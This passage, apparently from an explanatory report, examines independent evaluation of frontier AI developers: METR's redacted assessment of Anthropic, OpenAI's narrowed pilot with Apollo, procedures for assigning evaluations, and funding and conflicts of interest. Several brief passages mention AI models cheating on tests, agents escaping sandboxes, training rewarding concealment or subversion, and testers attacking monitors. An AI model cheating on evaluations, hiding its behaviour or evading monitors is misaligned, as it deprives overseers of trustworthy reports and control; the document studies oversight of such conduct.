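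METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, a question that none of OpenAI's four assessors will answer in this phase. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to a German version of the report's summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, so the work started a month before Amodei's pledge. They saw training measurements, benchmark results for internal models and forecasts for future ones, and interviewed people about them. NPR says the report shows that Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development significantly, and that it has led to calls for new regulation.

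Readers cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was able to disclose the redactions and list important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

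Gyges argues that METR's judgement is not independent enough for that. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The comparison with bank supervisors is weak on this last point, since a bank can't revoke its supervisor's authority.

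The conflict of interest would worry readers less if they could see the evidence. METR's conclusions about Anthropic were neither flattering nor commercially convenient, which is some evidence that it didn't go easy on the company, but a single report can't settle the matter. A second evaluator with the same access could help by reading the redacted evidence separately and saying whether it agreed. The open letter's signatories had asked for this kind of comparison between organisations.

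### When the company chooses the questions

The agenda came partly from outside OpenAI. Apollo specialises in evaluating subversion, and under its principles, evaluators should build assessments around the developer's safety claims. Specific claims give evaluators something they can prove false and stop a company from answering criticism with vague assurances.

A claim can be true and still leave out most of the risk. For example, "Training did not incentivise subversion" could refer to every model OpenAI is developing or to a few weeks of work on one of them. This has already caused tension. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reports that, according to Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, OpenAI has narrowed the work to "one part of one model's training". Apollo had also said that the pilot fell short of its standards for a credible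 embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale think it may not be able to reach a definitive result.

If Meinke is right, readers could infer little from a favourable report about OpenAI's other models or the rest of that model's training. OpenAI could still truthfully announce that independent assessors had found no incentive for subversion, and many people would think this covered more than Apollo had tested. Apollo can reduce this risk by stating the scope next to the conclusion, and it plans to list the questions it could not assess, but it has less control over how OpenAI quotes the report.

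A company that picks the questions is also likely to leave out those it has not thought of or would rather avoid. OpenAI's staff know better than anyone which training runs look suspicious, so their suggestions are valuable, but the evaluators also need some time and access that the company has not already assigned to specific questions. METR can choose what to investigate, but only within one training run. If it finds a behaviour that probably started in an earlier run, it will need OpenAI's permission to trace it back.

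Apollo's six people cannot test another developer's models during those four months, and METR was already behind on measuring the time horizons of new models. When a developer offers rare access, an evaluator has good reason to accept even if a different question matters more, because the offer may not come again. A few companies can therefore influence what the field studies by choosing what access to offer.

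Transluce's record of refused requests could be the most useful protection available under the current terms. If all four evaluators published one, readers could see which questions OpenAI would not let anyone pursue, and whether it had refused the same request from several of them. Transluce's pilot should end in mid-January 2027, before the larger assessment it hopes to begin early that year. A published list of refusals would strengthen Transluce's position in negotiating the terms of that assessment.

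## A procedure for deciding who should build which evaluation

OpenAI and its four evaluators divided their work through private negotiation, within the limits of the access the company was willing to give. An alternative is to start with the question to be answered and ask who is best placed to build a test for it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from the Oxford Martin School, proposes a procedure for this. It covers development, which includes deciding what to test, writing the tasks, finding ways to get the model's best performance and setting the marking rules. The memo acknowledges that developing a test, running it and judging the results are often hard to separate.

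The procedure adapts earlier research on audits. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly in the United States. Government bodies did more of the work themselves where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, companies' claims were expensive to verify and the information was sensitive. In aviation, government bodies help to design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio equipment, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only checks the auditors. The study did not measure whether these arrangements prevent harm, so it gives only modest support for copying them.

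### Four ways to build an evaluation

A government institute can build an evaluation alone. It can use classified information and does not depend on developers for money, but building alone is expensive and does little to help outside evaluators develop.

The institute can also hire contractors to work alongside its staff. This adds specialist knowledge and keeps the government closely involved, but coordination takes time and the institute still needs many staff of its own.

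A third option is to give outsiders grants to work independently. They can try unusual methods, and several groups can study the same question and compare results, but the funder has less control over quality. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, funded several benchmarks that other organisations built and the UK and US institutes later used to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

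Finally, the developer can build the evaluation itself, voluntarily or because a government requires it. This is often the cheapest option because the developer already has the expertise and the model, but it also has an incentive to build a test that its model will pass.

### Eight criteria and two steps

The memo's abstract promises nine criteria for choosing between these options, but the body numbers only eight. Four concern the risk:

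- the subject expertise needed
- how sensitive the information is
- how urgently somebody needs the evaluation
- whether the builder has good incentives to prevent the harm

The other four concern the method:

- the access to a model needed to build the test
- the cost of development
- the technical expertise needed
- how easily others can verify that the test works

An appendix also rates how uncertain each risk is, which is not a separately numbered criterion in the body of the memo. This may be the missing ninth criterion, but the memo does not say so.

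The first step is to rule out anyone who lacks the skills, security clearance, access or money to build the evaluation. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against exaggerating the need for clearance, since a test of whether a model can help with ordinary laboratory problems may need no secret information. They also distinguish the access needed to build a test from the access needed to run it. Evaluators can often write tasks without seeing the model they will test. But if a developer plans to release a model's weights, the people building a misuse test need to be able to retrain the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

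The second step in the memo's procedure is to choose the most suitable of the capable organisations. This depends on which one would build an effective evaluation fastest or most efficiently, and which is independent enough given how serious the risk is. If a capable organisation has a conflict of interest, the choice also depends on whether a public body could detect a faulty evaluation, and how long that would take. A developer might therefore be an acceptable choice if the test is easy to check, but a poor one if outsiders have to take the results on trust.

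A weakness of this order is that the first step can eliminate a good evaluator over a problem that could be fixed. For example, a university may have the right experts but no access to an unreleased model. The memo suggests on-site work and special research connections to widen access. In the African projects and joint tests that Adan and colleagues studied, evaluators who controlled the design but not the computing power, data, funding or model access never had more than partial independence. If a government sorts evaluators only by what they can do today, it will keep choosing those that already have these resources.

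### Where the memo's three examples land

| Evaluation | What building it requires | The memo's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, tested with deep access to the model | Rare skills, possibly classified information, extensive model access | Government institutes and related public bodies |
| Whether a model helps with bioweapons using unclassified information, tested with a human uplift study | Rare subject expertise, but little sensitive information or model access | Fund several third parties, and perhaps require developers to build tests that others can verify |
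| Whether a model helps with cyber misuse, tested through ordinary access | Moderately rare skills, some sensitive information, no special access | The same as for the uplift study |

Government should build the first evaluation because few others could do so safely. Its weapons experts can contribute their knowledge without passing secrets to a contractor, and an institute can keep the questions and results secure.

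The second evaluation does not need that protection. Few people are good at building biosecurity evaluations, and a model could help in many different ways, so there is a case for paying several groups to try different approaches. The same answer applies to the cyber example, partly because expertise already exists both inside and outside government.

Only the first risk stays within government, because of classified information and model access, which the first step covers. Severity cannot explain the difference, since all three risks could cause great harm to people outside the company. The second step therefore has little effect in these examples. None of them ends with an institute hiring contractors, although that might suit a cyber evaluation in which only a few tasks depended on secret intelligence.

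### Applying the procedure to a repeat biology trial

The memo does not discuss two neglected tasks, repeating an evaluation and measuring energy use. The following assignments apply its criteria to them.

| Criterion | Repeat biology uplift trial on current models | Energy use of a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Subject expertise | Rare | Fairly common among engineers |
| Sensitive information | Little, though publication needs care | Commercial secrets |
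| Urgency | High, because models change quickly | Lower |
| Developer's incentive | To find little or no uplift | To report a low figure |
| Access | Models with their safety classifiers off | Records of chips, running time and electricity |
| Cost | High | Low for the developer |
| Technical expertise | Trial design and statistics | Measuring and dividing up a data centre's electricity |
| Ease of verification | Good, if the trial is large and registered in advance | Good, if someone can inspect the records |

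The 2025 biology trial is close to the memo's second example, but it makes two of the memo's assumptions look wrong. According to the memo, an uplift study would be relatively cheap to develop because it would not involve a long process of trial and error. Hong and colleagues consulted experts and ran pilot tests, but still badly overestimated how many people would finish. They suggest larger pilots or longer trials. Paying participants in a trial about four times as large would cost nearly $2 million.

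The memo also assumed that such a study would need little access to the model, which may be true while researchers are writing the protocol. But running the trial requires models with the safety classifiers switched off, which ordinary customers can't get. Without that access, a failure to find uplift might only show that the safeguards had blocked the participants' questions.

Several organisations could still do this work if developers cooperate. Active Site, which ran the first trial, has a tested protocol and experienced staff. A university could provide a laboratory and researchers. A developer could pay for the trial and supply its newest models. UK AISI has relevant expertise but can run few studies that take this long.

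Active Site could run a repeat trial fastest, since it could adapt its old design. The developer is not independent enough to organise the trial, because it would benefit from a reassuring result. Active Site is not fully independent of developers either. They helped to fund its earlier trial through an industry body, which had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. A repeat trial could keep the experts on that board and leave out the funders.

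The memo's question about verification is useful here, but a public body would have to ask it before the trial starts. The 2025 trial's protections against manipulation would not stop an organiser from recruiting too few people to detect a real effect, which can produce a reassuring result without any falsification. An institute should therefore check the number of participants and the expected completion rate as well as the final analysis.

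The quickest option is to reuse the old protocol with another 150 or so people, but the result could easily be inconclusive again. A larger pilot would delay the trial, and the models would be further out of date by the time it ran. Even so, some delay is worth accepting to add participants or to use progress through the steps as the main outcome.

Active Site or a similar group should probably run the trial, with a government institute negotiating access to the models and reviewing the design. The memo suggests this kind of brokering for severe risks, so that evaluators depend less on contracts with developers. The institute would help most by securing the models for the whole trial, because a developer that could withdraw them halfway through would still have power over the researchers.

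### Applying the procedure to energy use

For energy use, the criteria point to different organisations for different parts of the job. Many engineers could design a method for measuring it, but only the developer, sometimes with the company that rents it computing power, has the records needed to apply that method to a closed model. The first step therefore leaves almost no choice about who collects the data, and the later questions about speed and independence can't change the answer.

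Designing the method is a separate task that the developer does not need to control. If the final training run uses 20 million kilowatt-hours and the abandoned experiments before it use another 30 million, the developer could accurately report either 20 million or 50 million. An outside group should decide what counts, so that companies can't each choose the most flattering definition. The group could test the method on open models first, as Stein and colleagues recommend for evaluators who lack access to closed ones.

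An auditor would then have to check the developer's figures. If a company used 50,000 chips for 60 days, and each drew an average of 1 kilowatt including cooling, training would have used 72 million kilowatt-hours. A reported total of 20 million would need an explanation. The auditor does not need to understand how the model works to notice the discrepancy, but does need evidence of how many chips were used and how long they ran.

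Stein and colleagues put carbon emissions in the same category as data and quality management. They think private auditors under public supervision may be able to audit this category more efficiently than a government institute. That seems right for energy, since institutes have few staff and other companies can check electricity records. Outsiders would write the method, the developer would supply the data and a private auditor would verify it, which combines the memo's options.

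The choice of criteria affects an evaluation's priority more than it affects who should do the work. Energy reporting would cost developers little and be fairly easy to verify, but it does not address sudden, severe harm, to which the memo gives most weight. A government that ranked evaluations by severity would keep postponing it, while one that ranked them by how much it could learn per hour of staff time might do it first.

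### Should the same organisation test and judge?

In both assignments, one organisation produces the evidence and another checks it. Buck Shlegeris argues that this split may often be sensible, because generating facts and analysing evidence seem to need very different skills and there may be little benefit in combining them. He thinks outsiders should produce only a fairly small share of the facts needed to assess risk during the most dangerous period of AI development, with companies reporting the rest.

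Suppose a developer claims that the risk from its internal agents is low. That claim depends partly on whether its monitors would catch a misbehaving agent, which security testers check by attacking the monitors. Someone judging the overall claim has to know how far to trust that test and what other evidence matters, but doesn't have to be good at attacking monitors. Shlegeris doubts that having the security testers and the people making the overall assessment at the same organisation would help much.

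The biology trial supports his view. Researchers who had not run it worked out from its transcripts and notebooks that many participants had followed unworkable plans. Organisations can also borrow expertise without merging the two jobs. For example, Luca Righetti of METR was one of the trial's two senior authors.

Evidence analysts sometimes need to gather evidence themselves. Because METR had run its own tests, it knew about cheating that Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 had missed. At OpenAI, the team investigating the Hugging Face attack had to check for itself that it had nearly all the relevant transcripts.

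Even Shlegeris classes METR's Frontier Risk Report as both fact generation and evidence analysis. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research also combines the two. According to the terms Zvi quotes, Apollo gets training records and monitoring data "alongside the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing". If a record suggests that training rewarded concealment, Apollo can immediately test the relevant checkpoint. A separate testing organisation might need weeks to negotiate access, and by then the company might have changed the model.

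The memo gives another reason to keep the work together: interpreting a test's results may require knowing a lot about how the test was built. Good documentation can solve much of this problem, but that is harder when evaluators keep their tasks secret. A separate analyst would then need permission to see the tasks, or would have to trust the tester as well as the company.

Combining the jobs is therefore most useful when an investigator has to follow up unexpected evidence inside a company. It is less useful for a laboratory trial or a break-in test, where the work needs special skills and others can examine a complete record afterwards. An organisation that does both jobs should still have someone else review its conclusions, since it may be reluctant to find fault with its own test.

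### Choosing by comparative strength

The memo covers who could build a particular evaluation fastest, but not what that organisation would have to give up to build it. METR might be the best choice for each of several neglected tasks considered separately, but it can't do all of them.

Economists decide who should do which work by comparative advantage, giving each group the work where its lead is greatest or its disadvantage smallest. Suppose a specialist evaluator needs three weeks to test a company's monitoring and three to build a bias test. A university group needs twelve weeks for the monitoring test, because it has no experience of such systems, and four for the bias test. The specialist is faster at both.

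If each team splits its 24 weeks equally between the two kinds of work, together they complete five monitoring tests and seven bias tests. If the university instead works only on bias, it completes six bias tests. The specialist can build five monitoring tests in 15 weeks and use the remaining nine weeks to build three bias tests. Together they still complete five monitoring tests, but now nine bias tests instead of seven, with no extra staff.

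The same reasoning suggests that METR should leave energy audits to engineers, even if it could learn to do them well, because few others have its experience of attacking a developer's monitors. Stein and colleagues similarly advise evaluators to concentrate on one or two areas to build specific skills.

But specialisation has drawbacks. If METR is the only organisation that knows how to test monitors, nobody can properly check its work, and losing one agreement with a developer could stop the tests. Some work should therefore go to a slower organisation so that it can learn. This is why the memo's preference for funding several groups makes sense, even when one is clearly the best.

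### A suitable organisation may still do nothing

Thurnherr and colleagues concede that knowing who is best suited to build an evaluation is arguably not enough to create a working system. Their procedure usually identifies a kind of organisation, such as "third parties", and no particular organisation has to respond. The problem differs between the two neglected tasks. Several groups could run the biology trial, so each can leave it to the others or wait for somebody to organise access. Only developers can supply the energy records, and they have little reason to do so.

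Current rules do little to make developers cooperate with outside evaluators. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examines 136 provisions and finds that 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 for assessment by an independent third party, with some allowing either. Human uplift testing appears only twice, in the EU's code of practice and in UK AISI's 2024 description of its approach. Even a biology evaluator very well suited to this testing could find that no rule requires a developer to cooperate.

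The reason nobody is doing the work also matters. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes problems where experts lack a scientific or technical consensus from those where they broadly agree on what to do but organisations fail to do it. Energy reporting is mostly the second kind. The basic calculation is simple, so another study of who should measure energy use would achieve little. The biology trial has some of both problems. Researchers still disagree about how much uplift is enough to matter, and settling on a threshold before the next trial would make its result more useful to a government or developer.

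The memo proposes several ways to encourage outside evaluators, including accreditation, clearer legal liability and public guidance on which evaluations governments want. Guidance would have more influence if governments said that voluntary tests might later become mandatory. The memo warns that overly specific guidance could discourage evaluators from trying other ideas. Accreditation and guidance could make more organisations willing to run the biology trial, but neither would give an outsider access to the energy records.

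A stronger approach is to have somebody assign the work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes giving this job to a committee separate from both developers and evaluators. Evaluators would submit detailed plans, and the committee would consider their expertise, capacity, security and conflicts of interest before comparing costs. If several qualified, it could rotate the work among them. A developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not pick a replacement.

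The committee could also appoint a group of specialists, with one organisation responsible for the whole assessment. For the biology trial, a laboratory team, statisticians and an institute with model access could then work together. But the committee can only appoint evaluators who choose to submit a plan, and many of the proposed bodies, including the one that would manage assignments, do not yet exist. An auditor appointed to assess energy use would learn nothing unless developers had to provide their records.

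## Who pays for evaluation, and on what terms

Even a well-suited evaluator needs funding for staff and computing, and for participants if it runs a laboratory trial. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says the field still lacks a viable business model. So far, the money has come from donors, developers, investors and governments. A fifth possible source is a fund that developers would pay into together.

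| Source of money | Who chooses the question | Who can stop publication | Work without a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | The evaluator, or the donor if it earmarks the gift | The developer, if the access contract allows it | Possible if a donor cares about it |
| Developer fees or free computing | The developer and the evaluator, by negotiation | The developer, if the contract allows it | Unlikely |
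| Investors | The evaluator, guided by what will sell | Depends on contracts with customers | Other income has to pay for it |
| Public grants and contracts | Usually the government body | The government body or the developer, depending on the contracts | Possible if officials make it a priority |
| Pooled fund (proposed) | Not settled | Not settled | Possible if the fund reserves money for it |

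### Donations to METR

METR gets nearly all of its income from donations. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. CNBC compared that figure with the $13.6 million in contributions that METR declared in its tax filing for the whole of 2024.

METR can't necessarily spend five times as much each year, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes an earlier example. The Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund large projects, raised about $38 million for METR and RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. METR's share was about $17 million, more than all the contributions it declared that year, so it presumably recorded some of the money later.

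The new commitments are still far more than the roughly $15 million that METR had sought for its three main areas of work in 2026, so money is probably no longer its main constraint. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, and has struggled to hire researchers.

Donations allow METR to study questions that no customer has asked. It plans to spend the new money on areas including autonomous capabilities, AI systems that help to improve themselves, monitoring, risk assessments and incidents. These all fit its mission of working out whether developers might lose control of their AI, so a donor who wanted an energy audit or a bias test would need to fund another organisation.

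Funding from donations has not guaranteed METR the right to publish. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, and CNBC reports that OpenAI paid nothing for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and after the summer monitoring exercise METR could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions.

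METR has much better terms at Anthropic. Six of its researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's publications. It can request removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data or details of a model's architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. METR took no fee from either company, so the difference in terms comes from what each company was willing to agree to.

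### Conflicts that donations can leave

METR has become stricter about its donors. *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, an undated forum post, said METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI developers, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now says it can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

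Developers have never paid METR a fee, but they give it free access to models and a large amount of free computing. NPR reports that METR has acknowledged this gives it a reason to keep a "cordial relationship" with them. A developer could damage METR's research by withdrawing the access.

A donor to an evaluator may also own part of a developer. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a claim by the Substack writer Kevin Bass that METR depends indirectly on money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose foundation holds shares in Anthropic. Bass says the money reaches METR through Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos has not verified this. Neither organisation appears on METR's public list of supporters, but the list is incomplete. Moskovitz says that his foundation holds all his Anthropic shares and that they bring him no personal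 benefit.

Even if Bass is wrong about METR, a ban on developer fees would not prevent this kind of conflict, because the money would come as a charitable grant. Evaluators could reduce the problem by asking large donors to disclose their shares in AI companies. The study of 75 system cards found that a small set of funders supports the field, so one donor's holdings could affect several evaluators.

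Donors' beliefs can cause suspicion too. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good and has long been concerned about AI risk. Such ties might make an evaluator too alarmed about AI or, if its staff have friends at a developer, too trusting of that company. A wider range of donors would help with both problems.

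### When developers pay

Anthropic pays Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, to test its safeguards and whether its models behave in line with human values. According to CNBC, Anthropic said it was funding the work because it was important and urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

Accenture has a separate agreement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. NPR notes that the two companies' press releases did not address this potential conflict of interest. The agreement may be a bigger problem than the evaluation fee, because Accenture could lose business by reporting that the tools it promotes are unsafe.

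The financial terms of OpenAI's four November agreements are less clear. METR takes no payment for risk assessments. According to the terms Zvi quotes, OpenAI is providing Apollo Research with computing for its tests, which saves Apollo money but is not a fee. Whether OpenAI also pays Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire matters for judging their independence, and all four could settle the question by publishing the sums.

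An unpaid assessor can still depend on the company it assesses for future access. Transluce hopes to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Only OpenAI can give Transluce the access it needs for that study, and it could decide not to go ahead with the study if Transluce's first report is very critical.

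Fees increase the pressure. Suppose an evaluator gets a third of its income from each of three developers. If one leaves after a critical report, the evaluator still has to pay its staff, while the developer can hire another evaluator. Venkatasubramanian describes an auditor in this position wondering, "Is my business going to dry up?" Andrew Freedman of Fathom fears that evaluators who depend on developers for revenue will start approving whatever they see.

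Fees are also unlikely to pay for work on subjects such as data labour, which developers have little commercial reason to examine.

### Vals AI and its investors

Vals AI, founded in 2024, tests how well models do professional work. In August 2026, it announced a $40 million funding round that valued it at $400 million. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, according to Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation*. Vals can use this money to build tests before anyone orders them, but its investors will eventually want a return, which will have to come from customers.

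Vals's paying customers include the developers whose models it tests. Inc. Russia reports that they pay because the results help them find weaknesses and improve their models. Vals keeps its test material secret so that developers can't train on the answers. Its main subjects are law, finance and software, but it has also started work on mental health, biosecurity, cybersecurity and how models apply the Geneva Conventions.

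The work on mental health could help fill one of the gaps in outside testing, for as long as enough customers care about the results.

Rayan Krishnan, co-founder of Vals, compares the company's fees to those students pay to take the SAT, the American university entrance exam, according to Cadena 3's *Vals, respaldada por Andreessen Horowitz, busca ser el estándar*. But universities decide which exams to accept, so a student gains nothing by paying for an easier exam that universities don't recognise. An AI developer can often choose its evaluator or do without one.

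A better protection is that businesses use Vals' results to choose models, and Vals has started a programme for US federal agencies. These customers would have less reason to trust Vals if it gave developers flattering scores.

Businesses that use AI could be a large source of demand for evaluations. Miriam Vogel, who runs the non-profit EqualAI, pointed out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that most people encounter AI through banks, social media platforms and other companies that deploy it. A bank has good reason to pay for a test of whether a model gives accurate financial advice, but much less reason to pay for a test of whether agents can escape OpenAI's sandboxes, even though an escape could harm many people outside the bank.

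### Public grants and contracts

Governments can pay for evaluations whose benefits are spread across the public. UK AISI, for example, is one of METR's donors, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical help in assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. METR says the AI Office contract provides only a small part of its income.

A public body usually decides what its contracts cover, so the funding reflects the government's priorities. The AI Office, for example, has paid for work on loss of control. It could also pay for a method of measuring energy use if officials considered that a priority.

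Public funding can also create conflicts of interest. UK AISI is both a donor to METR and its partner, and often tests the same models. METR therefore has a mild financial reason not to criticise UK AISI's methods, although independent criticism is one of the main benefits of having two organisations do similar work.

### Grants aimed at missing tests

Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) tried to fill gaps by saying publicly which tests it wanted. In November 2023, it asked for proposals for benchmarks of AI agents. The results included LAB-Bench (which covers skills used in biology research), Cybench (a set of hacking challenges), and some of METR's task families. The UK and US institutes later used all three in their pre-release tests.

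These tests were useful but did not stay difficult for long. By early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten humans in two of LAB-Bench's five categories. Open Philanthropy also thought Cybench measured only a precursor to the most dangerous cyber abilities.

Its 2025 request therefore asked for work on three problems: existing tests were too easy or covered too few risks, researchers did not understand how to predict capabilities, and outside evaluators had too little access to models. It expected to offer between $200,000 and $5 million per project, over six months to two years. Anyone could apply by 1 April 2025, including people who wanted to start a new organisation, but for-profit companies had to meet a higher standard.

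For new tests, Open Philanthropy specified what it wanted in some detail:

- The test had to measure what AI agents can do, in a way that was relevant to a global catastrophe.
- The tasks would probably need to challenge the world's best experts and take them days or longer.
- Ideally, a high score would be strong evidence that a model could cause serious harm. Many existing tests could only offer reassurance when a model did badly.

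Open Philanthropy was particularly interested in funding tests of AI systems' ability to do AI research, carry out cyberattacks, undermine human oversight, and adapt quickly to hostile and unfamiliar environments. Applicants designed the tests, and could propose testing other abilities if they explained how those would lead to a catastrophe.

Open Philanthropy's funding conditions excluded much of the neglected work. The list did not include bias, energy use or data labour, and tests of these would rarely show how an agent could cause a catastrophe. A repeat of the biology trial did not fit the benchmark category either, because it would measure what people can do with a model's help. A smaller study comparing cheap tests with laboratory results might have fitted the second category, since Open Philanthropy wanted to know when a cheap test can indicate that an expensive one is worth running.

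Evaluators have built longer and more realistic tests since then, but other funders paid for some of them and developers also wanted harder tests, so it is hard to tell how much the 2025 request contributed.

Coefficient Giving has also funded Epoch AI, which can choose its own questions. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $70,000 in March 2025 for FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark, and $22.7 million in October 2026 for general support. Epoch AI can use general support to maintain its existing measurements, while a team with a one-off grant for a new benchmark may have no money left when the benchmark becomes too easy for models. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $2.7 million for a public tracker of data centres. The tracker could help an auditor judge whether a developer's energy figures are plausible, but it would not show which model used the electricity.

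Calls for proposals are often temporary. When Open Philanthropy published its 2025 request, it listed its 2023 call as on hiatus. By then, UK AISI's request for evaluations and METR's offer to pay for new tasks had closed. A group that built a test for one of these calls would have needed other funding to repeat or replace it.

### How a pooled fund would work

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, want developers to keep paying for evaluations but stop choosing who does them. Their plan has six steps:

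1. Leading AI companies pay into a common fund. Each might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and philanthropists could add to this.
2. The Frontier Model Forum brings the first members together and provides the initial money, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund.
3. An independent non-profit runs the fund, with input from industry and civil society.
4. The fund decides which assessors are eligible, based on criteria such as their record in red teaming and their internal security. It also approves a set of evaluation methods.
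5. The fund selects and pays an assessor for each company. The assessor gets secure access and can report interference through a protected channel.
6. After a set period, a different assessor takes over, as the rules for auditors of companies listed in the UK require.

Koivula and Tlaie use annual capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion for the top companies, which gives contributions of:

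0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

They say this is comparable to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. The contribution would rise automatically as a company invested more. But capital spending is a poor measure for a developer that rents its computing power, because rent is an operating cost. Such a company could train a very expensive model and contribute little, so the formula should probably count rent too.

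Five companies contributing an average of $20 million each would give the fund $100 million a year. Setting aside a fifth of that for neglected work would provide $20 million. Paying the participants in a 640-person biology trial would cost about $1.9 million, so the fund could afford a trial with each major generation of models, even after paying for staff and a laboratory.

However, the plan does not specify who would decide what an assessment covers. If the fund only commissioned standard assessments of its members' models, most of the money could go to testing severe risks that outsiders already test. Models from companies outside the fund might get no assessment. The administrators would need an explicit duty to look for gaps in testing.

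Koivula and Tlaie also want insurers to charge lower premiums to companies that pass credible assessments, and lawmakers to clarify who is liable when AI causes harm. Mandatory audits would create demand for evaluation more directly. California and dozens of countries want them, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

### Would the fund have prevented another Enron?

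Koivula and Tlaie support their plan with the example of Enron, an American energy company. Thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions when it collapsed in the early 2000s. Enron had also paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

A pooled fund would have stopped Enron from choosing and paying its auditor. But that auditor, Andersen, could still have sold Enron consulting services, whose fees Koivula and Tlaie emphasise. To remove this conflict, the fund would have to bar assessors from doing other business with the companies they assess. Under that rule, Accenture could not assess Anthropic while promoting Anthropic's products.

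According to Koivula and Tlaie, empirical research on financial auditing finds that auditors with an incentive to suit management are systematically biased towards conclusions that do so. Koivula and Tlaie do not give the size of the bias. It could be larger in AI evaluation, because evaluators have more discretion than accountants, who follow detailed common rules. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, for example, depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. But the bias could also be smaller, because many evaluators chose this work out of worry about AI and may be less eager to please a developer.

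The fund could help measure the bias by assigning assessors to companies at random and paying a second team to repeat some of the assessments without seeing the first results. If evaluators paid by the developer consistently reached milder conclusions than those paid by the fund, that would be good evidence that the source of the money affects their conclusions.

Even with these rules, the fund would not be independent of the industry as a whole. Its money would come mainly from developers, their industry body would help set it up, and companies would advise the people running it. An assessor would have less reason to protect a particular company, but might still hesitate to publish something that embarrassed every contributor, such as evidence that none of them could reliably monitor their own agents. As long as contributions were voluntary, companies could also respond to unwelcome findings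 by withdrawing from the fund.

A company could pay its share and still refuse to let an assessor see its internal systems. Under the plan, assessors must have sufficient access, but the fund would need a contract or a law to enforce that requirement.

Rotation could be difficult too, because there may be nobody else who can test a company's monitors as well as METR. The fund would have to start training a replacement long before the change.

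### AEF-1 and SecureBio

Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for an evaluation, including a list of questions about how the evaluators carried it out and any conflicts of interest. Several organisations have adopted the standard voluntarily. SecureBio, which helped write it, explains how it applies the standard to its biology assessments.

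| Subject | SecureBio's practice | Problem that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, and says if its access was insufficient | The developer can refuse |
| Money | Asks some companies to cover its costs, discloses whether it received funding, and never accepts money that depends on the results | It may still want future work |
| Independence | Lets no developer control its research; chooses the methods and writes its own public reports | The developer can decide whether to invite it |
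| Openness | Publishes its results and describes the model versions and the time it had | Outsiders can't check test questions that it keeps secret |
| Redaction | Withholds hazardous details, but does not let developers remove findings because they are unfavourable | A separate contract may restrict publication |

The rule on payment deals well with the crudest conflict of interest, since SecureBio would have to refuse a bonus from a developer for finding its model safe. Disclosure also lets readers take ordinary fees into account. But disclosure does less about the hope of being invited back, which an evaluator may not notice influencing its judgement.

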